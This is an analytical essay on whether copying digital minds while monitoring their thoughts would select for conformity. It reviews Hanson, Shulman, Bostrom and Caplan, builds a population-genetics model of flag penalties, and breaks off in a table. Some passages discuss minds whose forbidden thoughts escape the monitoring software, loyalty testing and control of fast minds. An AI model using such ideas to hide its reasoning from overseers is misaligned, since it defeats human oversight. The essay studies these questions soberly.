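# Selection for Conformist Thinking Among Copied Digital Minds Under Thought Oversight

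## Copied minds, monitored thought and the question of selection

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so its owner can copy it. An overseer with access to the running program might also inspect what the mind thinks, as well as what it says and does. Suppose employers copy the minds that do well, but copy a mind less once an overseer has found one of its thoughts suspicious. Over many rounds of copying, minds that never think anything suspicious could displace curious and dissenting ones. Nobody has tested this on digital minds. The relevant evidence comes from evolutionary theory, simulations, animal breeding, the history of censorship and experiments on present AI systems.

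Suppose a firm starts two copies of one mind on Monday and gives each a stack of insurance claims to check. By Friday both have done the work equally well, but one has also spent a few idle minutes wondering whether the firm's grounds for refusing claims are fair, and then whether it owes the firm obedience at all. The firm's monitoring software, which reads the thoughts of both, flags these thoughts as suspicious. The copy has broken no rule and may have dropped the idea within the hour. But the firm needs fifty minds for next week's job, and since both copies worked equally well, it makes all fifty from the one that wasn't flagged.

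A single choice like this is weak evidence of selection. If the odd thought was an accident of the week, the fifty new copies will have such thoughts just as often as copies of the other one would. The choice changes the population only if, by Friday, the two copies differed in a trait that leads to odd thoughts and that their own copies would inherit.

### Terms

Writers disagree about what counts as a digital mind. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin apply the term only to conscious individuals whose psychological states arise from an inorganic computational substrate. The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* requires only enough evidence that an AI system matters morally to warrant some consideration, even as a precaution. Whether any present system has morally relevant mental states is unsettled, according to *Digital Minds*, an introductory guide updated in May 2026. These questions need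 not be settled to study selection, because copying works the same way whether a system has experiences or only behaves as if it did. They do matter for judging whether the outcome would be bad for the minds themselves.

An emulation is a digital mind made by modelling a particular human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* acknowledges that the technology is hypothetical but argues that it is realistic. Much of the thinking about copied minds began with emulations. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes how an operator could store snapshots, or saved states, of an emulation at regular intervals and find the one taken when it was working best. For each short task, the operator would start a new copy from that saved state and delete the copy when the task was done. All the copies descended from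 one original mind form a lineage. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, also use "lineage" for AI agents, where it can mean the running instances of a model family or the successive versions of an agent.

Thought oversight is the inspection of a mind's thoughts by an authority that can act on what it finds. Shulman imagines testers who try to learn where copies' loyalties lie by giving them psychological examinations, putting them in staged situations and observing the emulation software directly. Only the direct observation is thought oversight in the strict sense, since an employer can also stage a situation for an ordinary human. A flag is a mark an overseer puts on a mind because one of its thoughts matched a forbidden or suspicious pattern. The match may be mistaken, as when a mind plotting a detective story is flagged for planning a theft.

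Conformist cognition is thinking that stays within approved or common patterns and so is seldom flagged. A mind can also go unflagged because its forbidden thoughts take a form that the monitoring software doesn't recognise. An employer who copies unflagged minds copies both kinds and cannot distinguish them using the flag record alone.

### Three conditions for selection

Selection is a change in a population that occurs because some heritable types leave more copies than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) gives the usual statement of its requirements: individuals must vary, the variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents must resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. The population will change while all three conditions hold. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls Lewontin's summary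 perhaps the most commonly cited, then offers refinements.

Selection requires variation, which copying seems to threaten because two copies of one saved state begin identical. They soon differ because they have different experiences, but whether those differences reach the next round depends on which state the employer copies. If the firm makes its fifty new workers from the unflagged mind as it was on Friday, they inherit any changes from that week. If it returns to Monday's snapshot, those changes are lost and the firm has selected nothing. Shulman proposes this kind of reversion to keep copies' values from drifting. Differences between lineages would survive it, because lineages founded by different people, or by differently built AI systems, differ from the start.

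Present AI may lack the variation that selection requires. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that many models are monolithic entities that cannot generate heritable variation by themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, still expects variation, because companies, armies and private users will adapt agents to their own purposes, and the agents will come to differ in their goals, their planning ability and how they understand the world.

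The inheritance condition is easier to satisfy, because Lewontin's argument requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, whether genes or culture produce it. Copying a file produces a very strong correlation. Hendrycks notes that the theory does not require copying, since a new system that imitates an old one, or learns from its data, also resembles it to some degree.

Minds can be copied unequally even if no one deletes the flagged ones and hardware is plentiful. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises. A flagged lineage could likewise keep growing while shrinking as a fraction of the whole. Lewontin also describes a case closer to that of monitored minds, in which Sol Spiegelman's group let RNA molecules replicate in a test tube and a mutant arose that resisted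 a chemical inhibitor of RNA synthesis. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute. With it, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Thought oversight would act like the inhibitor, creating a difference in copying rate between two types of mind that had previously been copied equally. The inhibitor also slowed the resistant RNA, much as a perfectly orthodox mind would lose some copies to mistaken flags.

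Employers already treat AI agents in ways that produce unequal copying. Brennan and colleagues mention a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. In both cases, whether an instance persists depends on what it did. Thought oversight allows this to depend on what it thinks as well.

Who does the selecting also matters. Participants in a recent dispute over evolving AI distinguish "breeder" settings, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises without human control. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who thinks the danger is overstated, writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. By that test the insurance firm is a breeder, although it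 wanted only competent workers and no trouble, and nobody there chose conformity as a goal.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding under human control can still go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their outward traits and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Reading thoughts seems to address this problem by making inner traits visible to the breeder, but it also lets selection act on thoughts that never lead to actions, which it previously passed over. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the system surrounding a model as well as the model itself. That advice fits this case well because the loop of working, monitoring and copying would make a population of the firm's minds evolve, even though neither of its two minds is itself evolving.

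Such a loop advances with each round of copying. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters rather than clock time, and that many AI generations could fit into minutes. Working out how many rounds a given penalty would need to take effect requires a mathematical model.

### What a copy receives

A copied mind receives everything in the saved state, including inborn temperament, memories, habits, skills, opinions and fears, whereas a child inherits genes and can acquire its parents' opinions only by learning them. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics Lamarckian, in contrast to Darwinian inheritance, which leaves out whatever an organism picked up during its life. *Instrumental succession* applies this contrast to language models, whose training builds frequent human habits of expression into the system. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announcing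 an earlier paper by Müller and colleagues, also lists the inheritance of acquired traits among the differences between evolvable AI and organisms.

This greatly widens what selection can act on. In the insurance case, the two minds had the same temperament because they were the same mind on Monday. The only difference between them may have been a document that one read on Tuesday. In a human population, that difference would be lost when the person died unless somebody passed it on, whereas here all fifty copies of the unflagged mind start without having read the document.

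Acquired traits can also be short-lived. A mind can drop an opinion the day after forming it, and a copy that inherits the opinion can reason its way out of it. For selection to add up over many rounds, the trait that gets copies flagged has to survive both copying and each copy's working life. A settled habit of following stray questions would last long enough, though a single stray question probably would not.

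### Selection and self-censorship

Because copies inherit what their predecessors learned, either selection or self-censorship can produce a population whose thoughts are rarely flagged. An employer might start with fifty curious minds and fifty cautious ones. Under selection, no mind changes its ways, but the employer makes fewer copies of the curious ones until few remain. Under self-censorship, the employer replaces nobody, and the curious minds learn which thoughts bring trouble and stop having them. The overseer's records would look alike in both cases, with fewer flags each month.

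The distinction is an old one in biology. Levins and Lewontin, in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, contrast variational change, in which the mix of differing individuals changes, with transformational change, in which the individuals themselves change. The transformational theories they describe involve an unfolding from within, so the parallel with a mind that reacts to punishment is loose, but both cases raise the same question of whether the mix or its members are changing.

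Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model selection and learning together in a population in a new environment. Selection changes average behaviour by shifting each lineage's share of the population, while learning changes it by shifting what each lineage passes on. The two processes interfere with each other. As a poorly adapted lineage learns, its disadvantage shrinks, and selection against it weakens. If the same holds for monitored minds, a curious lineage that quickly learns caution may keep its numbers but lose its curiosity. Selection would have little effect where minds quickly learn to censor themselves, and would matter most among minds that cannot or will not learn to avoid flags.

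Copying gives self-censorship a wider reach among digital minds than it has among humans. Suppose an overseer punishes one mind for a line of thought, the mind learns to avoid it, and the employer then makes ten thousand copies. All of them begin with the aversion, though the overseer punished only their predecessor. Selection can then act on the difference between this cautious lineage and a more open one, just as it would if the difference were inborn.

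Selection is probably harder to reverse than self-censorship. In Lo and Zhao's model, which leaves out mutation, selection cannot introduce a behaviour that no individual has. If an employer has deleted every dissenting lineage along with its saved states, ending the oversight does not bring them back. A mind that merely censors itself might resume its old habits once the overseer has gone. But in Brennan and colleagues' model of agents that learn rules of conduct from experience, the amount of contrary experience needed to undo a disposition grows in proportion to the experience behind it, except in agents with short memories. Copies that have inherited caution over a few hundred rounds might have no old habits to resume.

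### Homogeneity and conformity

A population of minds is homogeneous if its members are alike, and conformist if they are alike in keeping their thinking within approved bounds. A million copies of one heretic would be homogeneous but not conformist. Members of a conformist population could still differ widely in their mathematics, music and humour while all avoiding the same few forbidden subjects.

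Copying successful minds makes a population more uniform, even without an overseer. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* observes that natural selection alone reduces variation over time, and that mutation is the natural way to restore it. If the firm copies only its best claims-checker, even one that is only slightly better than the others, it will end up with many copies of one mind, whatever that mind believes.

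Something similar happens when ideas are copied instead of minds. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each simulated scientist sampled data from an artificial world, fitted a small neural network to it as a theory, and sometimes copied parts of a colleague's network. The scientists could judge a theory only by the data already collected, while the experimenters could check it against the true structure of the world. When scientists strongly preferred to copy the theories that seemed most successful, the community explored a narrower range, even though no authority forbade or punished any theory. It discarded poor theories efficiently but failed to find better ones.

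Given this result, testing the hypothesis about oversight would require two societies of copied minds with the same rule for rewarding good work, one with flags and one without. If the monitored minds had become much alike after a thousand rounds, that alone would not show that the flags were responsible, since the minds might have become alike without them. The test would be whether the monitored minds had shifted further towards approved thought than the unmonitored ones.

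### What the claim needs

Thought oversight can select for conformity only if some minds are flagged more often than others and their copies inherit the reasons for the difference. Random flags from noisy monitoring software would waste good workers without changing the character of the population. The same is true of flags caused by the job, since any mind assigned to study poisons might trip the monitor every day.

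For conformist thinking to be selected, flags must also reduce copying on balance. The insurance case assumed that the minds did equal work, which may not be true in real cases. If following stray questions also makes a mind better at its job, an employer may overlook the flags, or the mind may get enough extra jobs to produce more copies than the flags prevent. If flags led only to a conversation with the flagged mind, oversight would exert no selection, though it might well teach self-censorship.

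Finally, selection narrows a population only if nothing restores variety as fast as selection removes it. New experience, deliberate modification, newly founded lineages and old saved states could all restore it. Unstable rules might too. Brennan and colleagues model an environment that rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and the opposite action in the other 20 percent, with every copy in a generation facing the same conditions. This favours a lineage that divides its copies 80 to 20 between the two actions, because a lineage whose copies all act alike dies out the first time the other action is rewarded. If the environment always rewards the same action, the fastest-growing lineage is the one whose copies all take it. The model makes the harsh assumption that copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. Even so, it suggests that an overseer with a fixed list of forbidden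 thoughts would narrow a population more than one whose list kept changing in ways the minds could not foresee.

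## What theorists of digital minds predict

Most writing about societies of copied minds comes from economists and philosophers, who began with emulations and reasoned from market competition and evolutionary theory. The main writers each argue for some of the steps by which cheap copying could lead to conformist thinking, but they disagree about how far competition would drive that process.

### Cheap copying and the return of selection

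The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheap copying would make Darwinian selection of human values powerful again. He thinks this selection is weak now because people reproduce slowly. The last few centuries of rising wealth span only about a dozen generations, and the world changes faster than inherited values can adapt. Emulations, which he then called uploads, need no childhood or fresh training, so their numbers could grow as fast as factories could build the hardware, provided someone paid for it. Copies would also inherit values so reliably that ideas picked up elsewhere would interfere less with selection.

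Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If she thinks little is enough, she and her copies keep copying until the wage for contract law falls to the least she will accept. By then, a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her. Other lawyers can refuse to work for that wage, but their refusal leaves more of the work to her. He concludes that the dominant values would soon be those of the few early uploads who would work for the lowest wages and who value life even when it is hard.

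Lenders would speed this up. A new copy needs a computer to run on, and Hanson expects investors to fund capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. This is guided selection, and it resembles selection for conformity, but the pliability concerns terms of work. A lender has no reason to care whether a contract lawyer doubts the official account of a war, as long as the lawyer repays the loan. To select like the insurance firm that copies only unflagged minds, lenders would also have to be able to read thoughts and treat odd ones as a credit risk.

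Hanson also names two forces that work against uniformity. A big family of copies would think too much alike to do well in trades that depend on creativity, although having many standard workers might be an advantage in contract law. And a mind with a million near-duplicates would try harder to be different, as he believes identical twins do when they grow up together. Over many rounds, he expects selection to favour whatever brings a lineage the highest long-term financial return and to remove "frills" that don't add to it. Selection might therefore keep or remove a habit of following stray questions, depending on whether the habit raises returns in a given job.

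In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes two futures that competition might produce. In one, emulations outsource more and more of their mental work to specialised modules, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so there is pressure to standardise, and eventually there may be nobody conscious left. In the other, minds stay conscious but the winners do nothing except work. Pursuits such as humour, art, philosophy and scientific discovery could disappear, because the tastes behind them suited our ancestors' circumstances and may not suit future ones.

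Bostrom presents both futures as possible but doesn't predict either or estimate its odds. He says we have no strong reason for or against thinking they are the default. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution can be trusted to produce good outcomes.

One of Bostrom's side arguments bears directly on thought oversight. People and animals do many things that look useless, such as writing poetry or growing an enormous tail, because they are hard-to-fake signs of hidden qualities. He doubts that wit and play would survive among digital minds for this reason, because an auditing firm could inspect a mind directly and certify the quality, much as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. If he is right, reading minds could remove one of the rewards for lively thinking even where no overseer disapproves of it. Auditors could also certify that a mind is pliable for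 the lenders Hanson describes.

### Trusted templates

In both accounts, conformity would be a by-product of the search for profit. Shulman's scenario is closer to selection under thought oversight, because somebody tests minds for loyalty and copies the ones that pass.

He first describes how an operator could raise productivity by putting thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different courses of teaching, using the best performers to build the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. The same methods could produce minds with motives the operator trusts. Once a saved state had passed loyalty tests, the operator could run any number of copies from it.

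Deletion on this scale works best with minds that don't object to it. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims, and he thinks people suited to joining one already exist. In a survey he cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an exact copy is built elsewhere. Competition would then spread this attitude. Once wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and minds that insist on their own survival can no longer afford the hardware. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind its neighbours and give up the ban.

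Shulman's paper thus combines inspection, unequal copying and an inherited trait, loyalty, which overlaps with conformist thinking but isn't the same. A loyal claims-checker might question the firm's grounds for refusing claims because she wants it to behave well. Whether she passes the test depends on how well the testers can tell criticism from betrayal. If they do this poorly, an employer who wanted only loyalty would also select for conformity.

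The paper also describes how copies of a mind saved in a trusted state could staff an "ideologically uniform" army, bureaucracy and police force. Frequently resetting them to that state would keep their views from drifting. Shulman imagines that there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. Taken literally, this would make half the population copies of a single mind before any selection among the other half. Such a force could ban weapons of mass destruction, control experiments on emulations and limit their copying. It could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. Rival countries could also police each other with joint teams of inspectors. The inspectors would send only short public messages, to prevent hidden codes, and would regularly return to a saved state so that they took no secrets home.

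In this scenario the police are uniform, but whether everyone else becomes so depends on the law. If officers looked only for bomb-making, they would not affect the range of religious opinion, however closely they read each citizen's mind. But officers ordered to find disloyal thoughts and given power over who may be copied would apply the penalty that selection for conformity needs.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. An operator who keeps returning to one saved state loses that learning and gets a mind that is good on average but worse at each task than the best specialist. Values may also be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. If its parts adapt to local conditions, their values may shift too, and finding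 and removing the differences could be expensive. Evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. Property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman wants from shared values more cheaply, especially since a mind could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before making the copies.

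These are good objections to running a civilisation from one saved state, but they are weaker against an employer who keeps a hundred different specialists and declines to copy any whose thoughts stray into a few forbidden subjects. That employer keeps the specialised learning and loses only what the forbidden thoughts contributed to the work. Hanson's point about agility suggests that this loss could be real, but that is an inference from evolutionary history and doesn't tell us how large the loss would be.

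### A thousand clans

Hanson expanded the 1994 scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls an emulation an "em" and a lineage a "clan". He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each descended from one human and known by a single name, such as John. Members of these clans would know each other very well and would discriminate against less common clans, so belonging to a rare clan would itself be a disadvantage.

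Hanson infers the personality of ems (brain emulations) from the traits that go with productivity today. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, emotionally stable, religious and married, and to get up early. They would work perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day, flatter their bosses more than we do and criticise them less. Their culture would value order and hierarchy more than ours does, and leisure and variety less. Hanson also expects most ems to be fifty or older in subjective years, and expects age to make them more agreeable but also more open, which would work against conformity.

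According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, Hanson thinks em society would be much more conformist and communal than present industrial societies. He expects this because nearly everyone an em met would be either a slightly different copy of itself or a copy from some long-established clan. Clans would also keep their members from arguing, to preserve unity, and neither of these pressures requires an overseer.

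The book does include oversight. Ems would agree to be placed occasionally in simulations they couldn't tell from real life. An em in any unusual situation would then suspect a test and act with special loyalty, which is a kind of self-censorship, at least of conduct. Police would use "spurs", short-lived copies that do one task and then retire or end. A police spur could search private information and report only violations of the law.

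That last arrangement would break the link between a mind's doubts and its chances of being copied, on which selection depends. The insurance firm sees every flag, so a mind can lose its fifty copies over an idle doubt. If a spur reads the doubt, finds nothing illegal and ends, the firm never learns of it and copies the doubter as readily as anyone else. The protection depends on what the list of violations includes, and a state could add doubt to it.

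Two of Hanson's other forecasts would preserve some variety. He expects teams to consist of ems who are alike in features such as age but differ in their information sources and thinking styles. He also expects employers to want little variation in output among workers but a lot among trainees.

Copying explains the preference for varied trainees. Suppose a firm trains 100 ems and then copies only the best one. If their output follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, the best should reach about 113. With a standard deviation of 15, the best should reach about 138. The failures cost little because the firm trains each of them only once, while it might copy the best em a million times. An employer has a reason to let trainees try odd approaches, and an overseer who removed the odd ones early would discard some of the best candidates. But ems can differ in output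 without differing in opinion, and the variety ends when the firm picks one em to copy, unless it has kept other lineages to train next time.

### Docility and profit

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thought the book had misjudged which people employers would copy. In a 2016 review for Econlib, he asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expected employers to select so heavily for docility that emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity.

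Caplan later argued that most people won't see emulations as human, so the law won't either. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what conditions the copies wake up in, and where neither morality nor law prevents it, they will follow their own interest, with slavery as an option. The one selfish reason to treat workers better is that a master doesn't know what they can do. Copying removes this ignorance, because the owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve and demand the same of all the others. He argued that this arrangement will last, because kinder treatment gets more expensive as the economy grows and emulations will be as docile as farm animals.

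In a 2016 post for Econlib, Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owner needn't spend anything on frightening them into obedience. The same logic applies to thought oversight. A mind whose thoughts are never flagged takes up none of a reviewer's time, so it is cheaper to employ than one that does equal work but is often flagged.

Hanson replied in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, another post on Overcoming Bias, that a trait has to be judged by its net effect, not by one advantage. Tall workers can reach high shelves, for example, but short ones can crawl through small tunnels. Employers sometimes need people who take the initiative, persuade others and think of new things. He wrote in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and that he had found nothing in dozens of articles on productivity to suggest that robot-like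 workers do best in modern jobs.

Hanson also looked for evidence in research on personality and slavery, which he summarised in *The Future of Slavery*. Psychologists class docility as part of passivity. Passive people tend to be neurotic, which lowers productivity. They also tend to be agreeable, which raises it in most jobs, and less open to new ideas, which matters more in some jobs than others. Hanson found no data on docility in slave markets, but he reports that buyers in the American South valued a guarantee that a slave would not run away, which looks like a premium on at least one part of docility.

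Hanson thinks harsh control suits only simple work, as the parable of the oarsman illustrates. A boss who can watch each rower can whip the slack ones, but if he knows only when the ship arrived, he can't tell laziness from bad weather, and neither whips nor bonuses achieve much. In complex jobs, workers see things that the boss doesn't, and resentful ones can do damage that nobody will trace to them, so the boss benefits from treating them well. Thought oversight would remove much of this reason for good treatment, because an overseer who can read a worker's mind knows whether he is trying and whether he is planning sabotage. But it would not give initiative to a worker who has none.

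The two also disagreed about how well fear motivates workers. Hanson held that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical labour. In their exchange at Econlib (2016), Caplan answered that the research behind this claim concerns workers who are free to quit, and cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and produced a bomb quickly. He admitted that this was a single example. The example is also in tension with the rest of his case, because if terror can get complex work out of people chosen for their talent, an owner has less need to breed for docility.

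In *The Age of Em*, Hanson replies more briefly that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. An owner gains the difference between a free worker's wage and the cost of keeping a slave running, so the gain disappears where competition has pushed wages down to that cost. A reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that if an em earns 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1 percent of its upkeep uses up the entire gain. But Hanson himself expects most wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, and an em that earned four times its running costs would leave an owner up to three quarters of its wage.

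The argument about profit concerns ownership, and free ems could still be docile if employers preferred to hire docile ones. Thin margins also work both for and against dissent, because they hurt employers who pay for thought-reading and turn away good workers over false flags, but also hurt minds that spend an hour a day wondering about things.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's argument, raised the problem of speed. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human lives through nearly three years in a day, so a human owner who checks on it daily knows little about its conduct. McCluskey expected firms under close human control to be too static to compete. Constant oversight of fast minds would need equally fast overseers, such as Shulman's police.

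Hanson has better evidence than Caplan about docility in people's complex work today, but none of it comes from workplaces where the boss can read thoughts. Caplan's argument is more convincing for short tasks with easily checked results. Such tasks could be common, since Hanson expects spurs to do most em work and many of their tasks to take about an hour.

### Cultures that cannot diverge

In later posts Hanson turned from workers to whole cultures. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* begins from his belief that human norms are drifting in harmful directions, because the world has few distinct cultures left and bad norms seldom destroy the societies that hold them. Digital minds might correct this drift if the law let them multiply freely, because their wages would fall to subsistence and cultures with bad norms would again succumb to poverty, disease or war. But humans might impose strong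 controls on them, out of hostility or fear that their values would be "misaligned", and minds that were effectively enslaved could not form separate cultures with their own norms.

In a second post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes this aim to people who want strong control of digital minds. He writes that they want the minds to stay servile and the minds' cultures to stay close to the dominant human one. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he adds that too much affection for AIs could also keep them from correcting cultural drift, if people protected them from market competition. He hopes for an attitude somewhere between love and hatred.

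In these posts Hanson allows that tight control could work for a while, whereas his reply to Shulman had stressed its drawbacks. The conformity he describes does not require selection among lineages, because controlled minds would stay within human culture if nobody let them leave it. The free competition he prefers would not protect dissenters either. It would end cultures as well as start them, and he expects cheaper travel and communication to push digital minds towards a single world culture, though the upheaval of the transition would be a source of variety.

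In the discussion under the second post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that his test for slavery is whether minds may evolve their own culture. By that test, cleaning houses for subsistence pay isn't slavery. A reader objected that digital minds increase the risk of permanently fixing one moment's values, because people can read and rewrite such minds directly, unlike brains. Hanson saw no reason to think the risk was much bigger. The reader's argument seems stronger, since direct access gives a ruler means of control that no human government has had.

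Holden Karnofsky describes one such method on his blog Cold Takes. Whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to reset the whole community, including its minds, to an earlier state whenever a chosen feature changed, such as who holds power or which religion is dominant. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the server, but anyone who wanted to might be light-years away. Karnofsky finds this disturbing but notes that the same method could permanently protect human rights.

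Resetting a community of digital minds to a saved state reverses both the changes in each mind and any selection among them since the save. If the community returned to the same state every month, its dissenters would remain indefinitely, but each reset would undo any progress they had made in persuading others. A ruler who wanted to eliminate the dissenters would have to remove them before saving a new state.

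### Competition and a single authority

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says his core disagreement with Caplan is over whether docile slaves are more productive than other workers. As Hanson reads him, Caplan thinks they are, and that competition will therefore turn workers into docile slaves unless moral feeling restrains it. Hanson thinks they are less productive. A similar question arises about dissenters. If they are worth more than they cost, a society that breeds them out will fall behind its rivals. Otherwise, employers will stop copying them whether or not anyone reads their thoughts.

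Both possibilities depend on competition, and Bostrom also considers a world without it. He wants some authority to protect minds that play and enjoy life, even if that reduces output. A local power that tried would lose ground to others that cared only about production, so he concludes that the task requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. By the same reasoning, a singleton could refuse to copy its best scientists because of what they think, without losing ground to a competitor. It would also have a motive, since Bostrom says that a stable singleton must prevent internal challenges to its constitution. But he adds that it need not forbid novelty, because it could intervene later if a development became dangerous.

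Theorists disagree about how likely such an authority is. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build, and that emulations might want one to escape ruthless competition. Hanson observes that species and firms share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, and he sees no reason to expect digital minds to jump to sharing them closely across a whole civilisation.

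Even where rivals exist, they may take a long time to pull ahead. Reason gives Hanson's baseline as an em economy that doubles at least every month, against about fifteen years for the human economy today. Suppose losing its dissenters made one society's economy grow 5 percent more slowly than its rival's. After two years, the rival's economy would be 2.3 times as large with monthly doubling, but only about 0.5 percent larger with doubling every fifteen years. Caplan considers monthly doubling wildly implausible. Hanson expects em growth to depend less on innovation than ours does, and more on adding hardware and workers, so losing original minds would slow growth less.

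A conformist society might also win a war before it fell behind. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would have a strong reason not to strike. A superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day could treat those deaths as ordinary turnover, so they might not deter it.

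## A mathematical model of copying with a penalty for flags

Hanson, Caplan and Shulman argue about which minds employers would copy, but none of them calculates how quickly a small penalty for flagged thoughts would change a population. Population genetics, the mathematics of how the mix of types in a population changes, provides a way to calculate this for any assumed penalty. Felsenstein (2019), in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics*, traces the field's basic equations for selection to a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane. The illustrative model below uses those standard equations. Its flag rates are guesses, so it can show how fast selection would act at a given penalty, but not how large the penalty would be.

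### Plain and curious minds

Suppose an overseer inspects n of a mind's thoughts in each generation (round of copying). Each thought has the same small probability q of drawing a flag, and the employer won't copy a mind that draws even one. The mind's chance of getting through a generation without a flag is (1 − q)^n. For small q this is almost exactly e^(−nq), where nq is the expected number of flags per generation.

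In one example, two types of mind, plain and curious, each have 10,000 thoughts inspected per generation. A plain mind draws an average of one flag per million thoughts, while a curious mind draws five because it follows more stray questions. The plain mind therefore averages 0.01 flags per generation and has a 0.990 probability of being copied, compared with 0.05 flags and a probability of 0.951 for the curious mind. In a firm with 1,000 of each, about 10 plain minds and 49 curious ones would leave no copies. A manager who looked at a single generation might not notice the difference, since 95 percent of the curious minds would still be copied.

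The selection coefficient, s, is the fraction by which one type's copying rate falls short of the other's. Here it is 1 − 0.951/0.990, or about 0.039. If the two types work equally well and their copies resemble them, the ratio of curious to plain minds shrinks by that fraction every generation. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of a free biology textbook, gives the number of generations a change takes as the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio changes, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of copying rates. For curious minds to fall from 50 percent of the population to 1 percent, the ratio has to go from 1:1 to 1:99, which takes ln 99 divided by 0.04, or about 115 generations.

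The number of copies the firm makes of each mind does not affect this result because, as Felsenstein shows, the mix of types depends only on the ratio of their copying rates.

The accuracy of the flags doesn't matter either, because the calculation doesn't include whether a flagged thought was dangerous, disloyal or even unusual. If every flag were a false alarm, set off by a detective story or an idle question about poisons, curious minds would still fall to 1 percent in 115 generations, provided they set off five times as many false alarms as plain minds.

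### How fast selection would act

If every flag rate is ten times higher, the chance of getting through a generation drops to 0.905 for plain minds and 0.607 for curious ones. The curious minds' share then falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in about 12 generations. Selection this strong does occur in nature. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a relative of HIV and treated with an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. If a single resistant virus arose among about 150,000 at the start of treatment, its descendants made up about 65 percent of the population four weeks later. At roughly one generation per day, this means the ordinary virus copied itself about 36 percent less per generation than the resistant one, close to the 33 percent difference between curious and plain minds in the high-flag case.

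Plain minds can take over even if they start out rare. The same chapter approximates the time a single favoured individual's type needs to take over a population of N as (2/s) ln N generations. One plain mind among a million curious ones would need about 690 generations, if its line survived the first few rounds, when bad luck could easily end it.

The speed of selection depends on the difference between the two types' expected flags, so copying more often doesn't speed it up by itself. A firm that copies ten times as often, after inspecting only 1,000 thoughts each time, needs ten times as many generations. Either way, the fall to 1 percent takes about 1.15 million inspected thoughts along each line of descent. This qualifies Hendrycks's point that the number of generations matters and clock time doesn't, because under thought oversight the speed depends on the amount of inspected thinking.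 At one inspected thought per second, 1.15 million thoughts take 13 days, and a mind running a thousand times faster would take about 19 minutes.

Human review would slow the process. If reviewers cleared nine flags in ten for both types before the employer chose, the fall would take about 1,150 generations instead of 115. But if reviewers were more familiar with the usual views of plain minds and cleared those minds' flags more readily, review could widen the gap between the types.

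### The break-even condition

The calculation so far assumes that curious minds are no better at their jobs. Suppose instead that they are more productive by a fraction b, and that an employer makes copies in proportion to output. Their share of the population then stays constant if (1 + b) × 0.951 = 0.990, which gives b of about 4.1 percent per generation.

The extra productivity curious minds need to offset flags is slightly more than the 3.9 percent by which flags reduce their copying. Felsenstein warns that a selection coefficient in favour of one type differs from the corresponding coefficient against the other. The difference is small when selection is weak and grows as selection gets stronger. With flag rates ten times higher, curious minds lose 33 percent of their copies and need to be 49 percent more productive to make up for it.

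| Flags per million thoughts, plain and curious | s | Generations for curious minds to fall from 50% to 1% | Extra productivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.005 | 920 | 0.5% |
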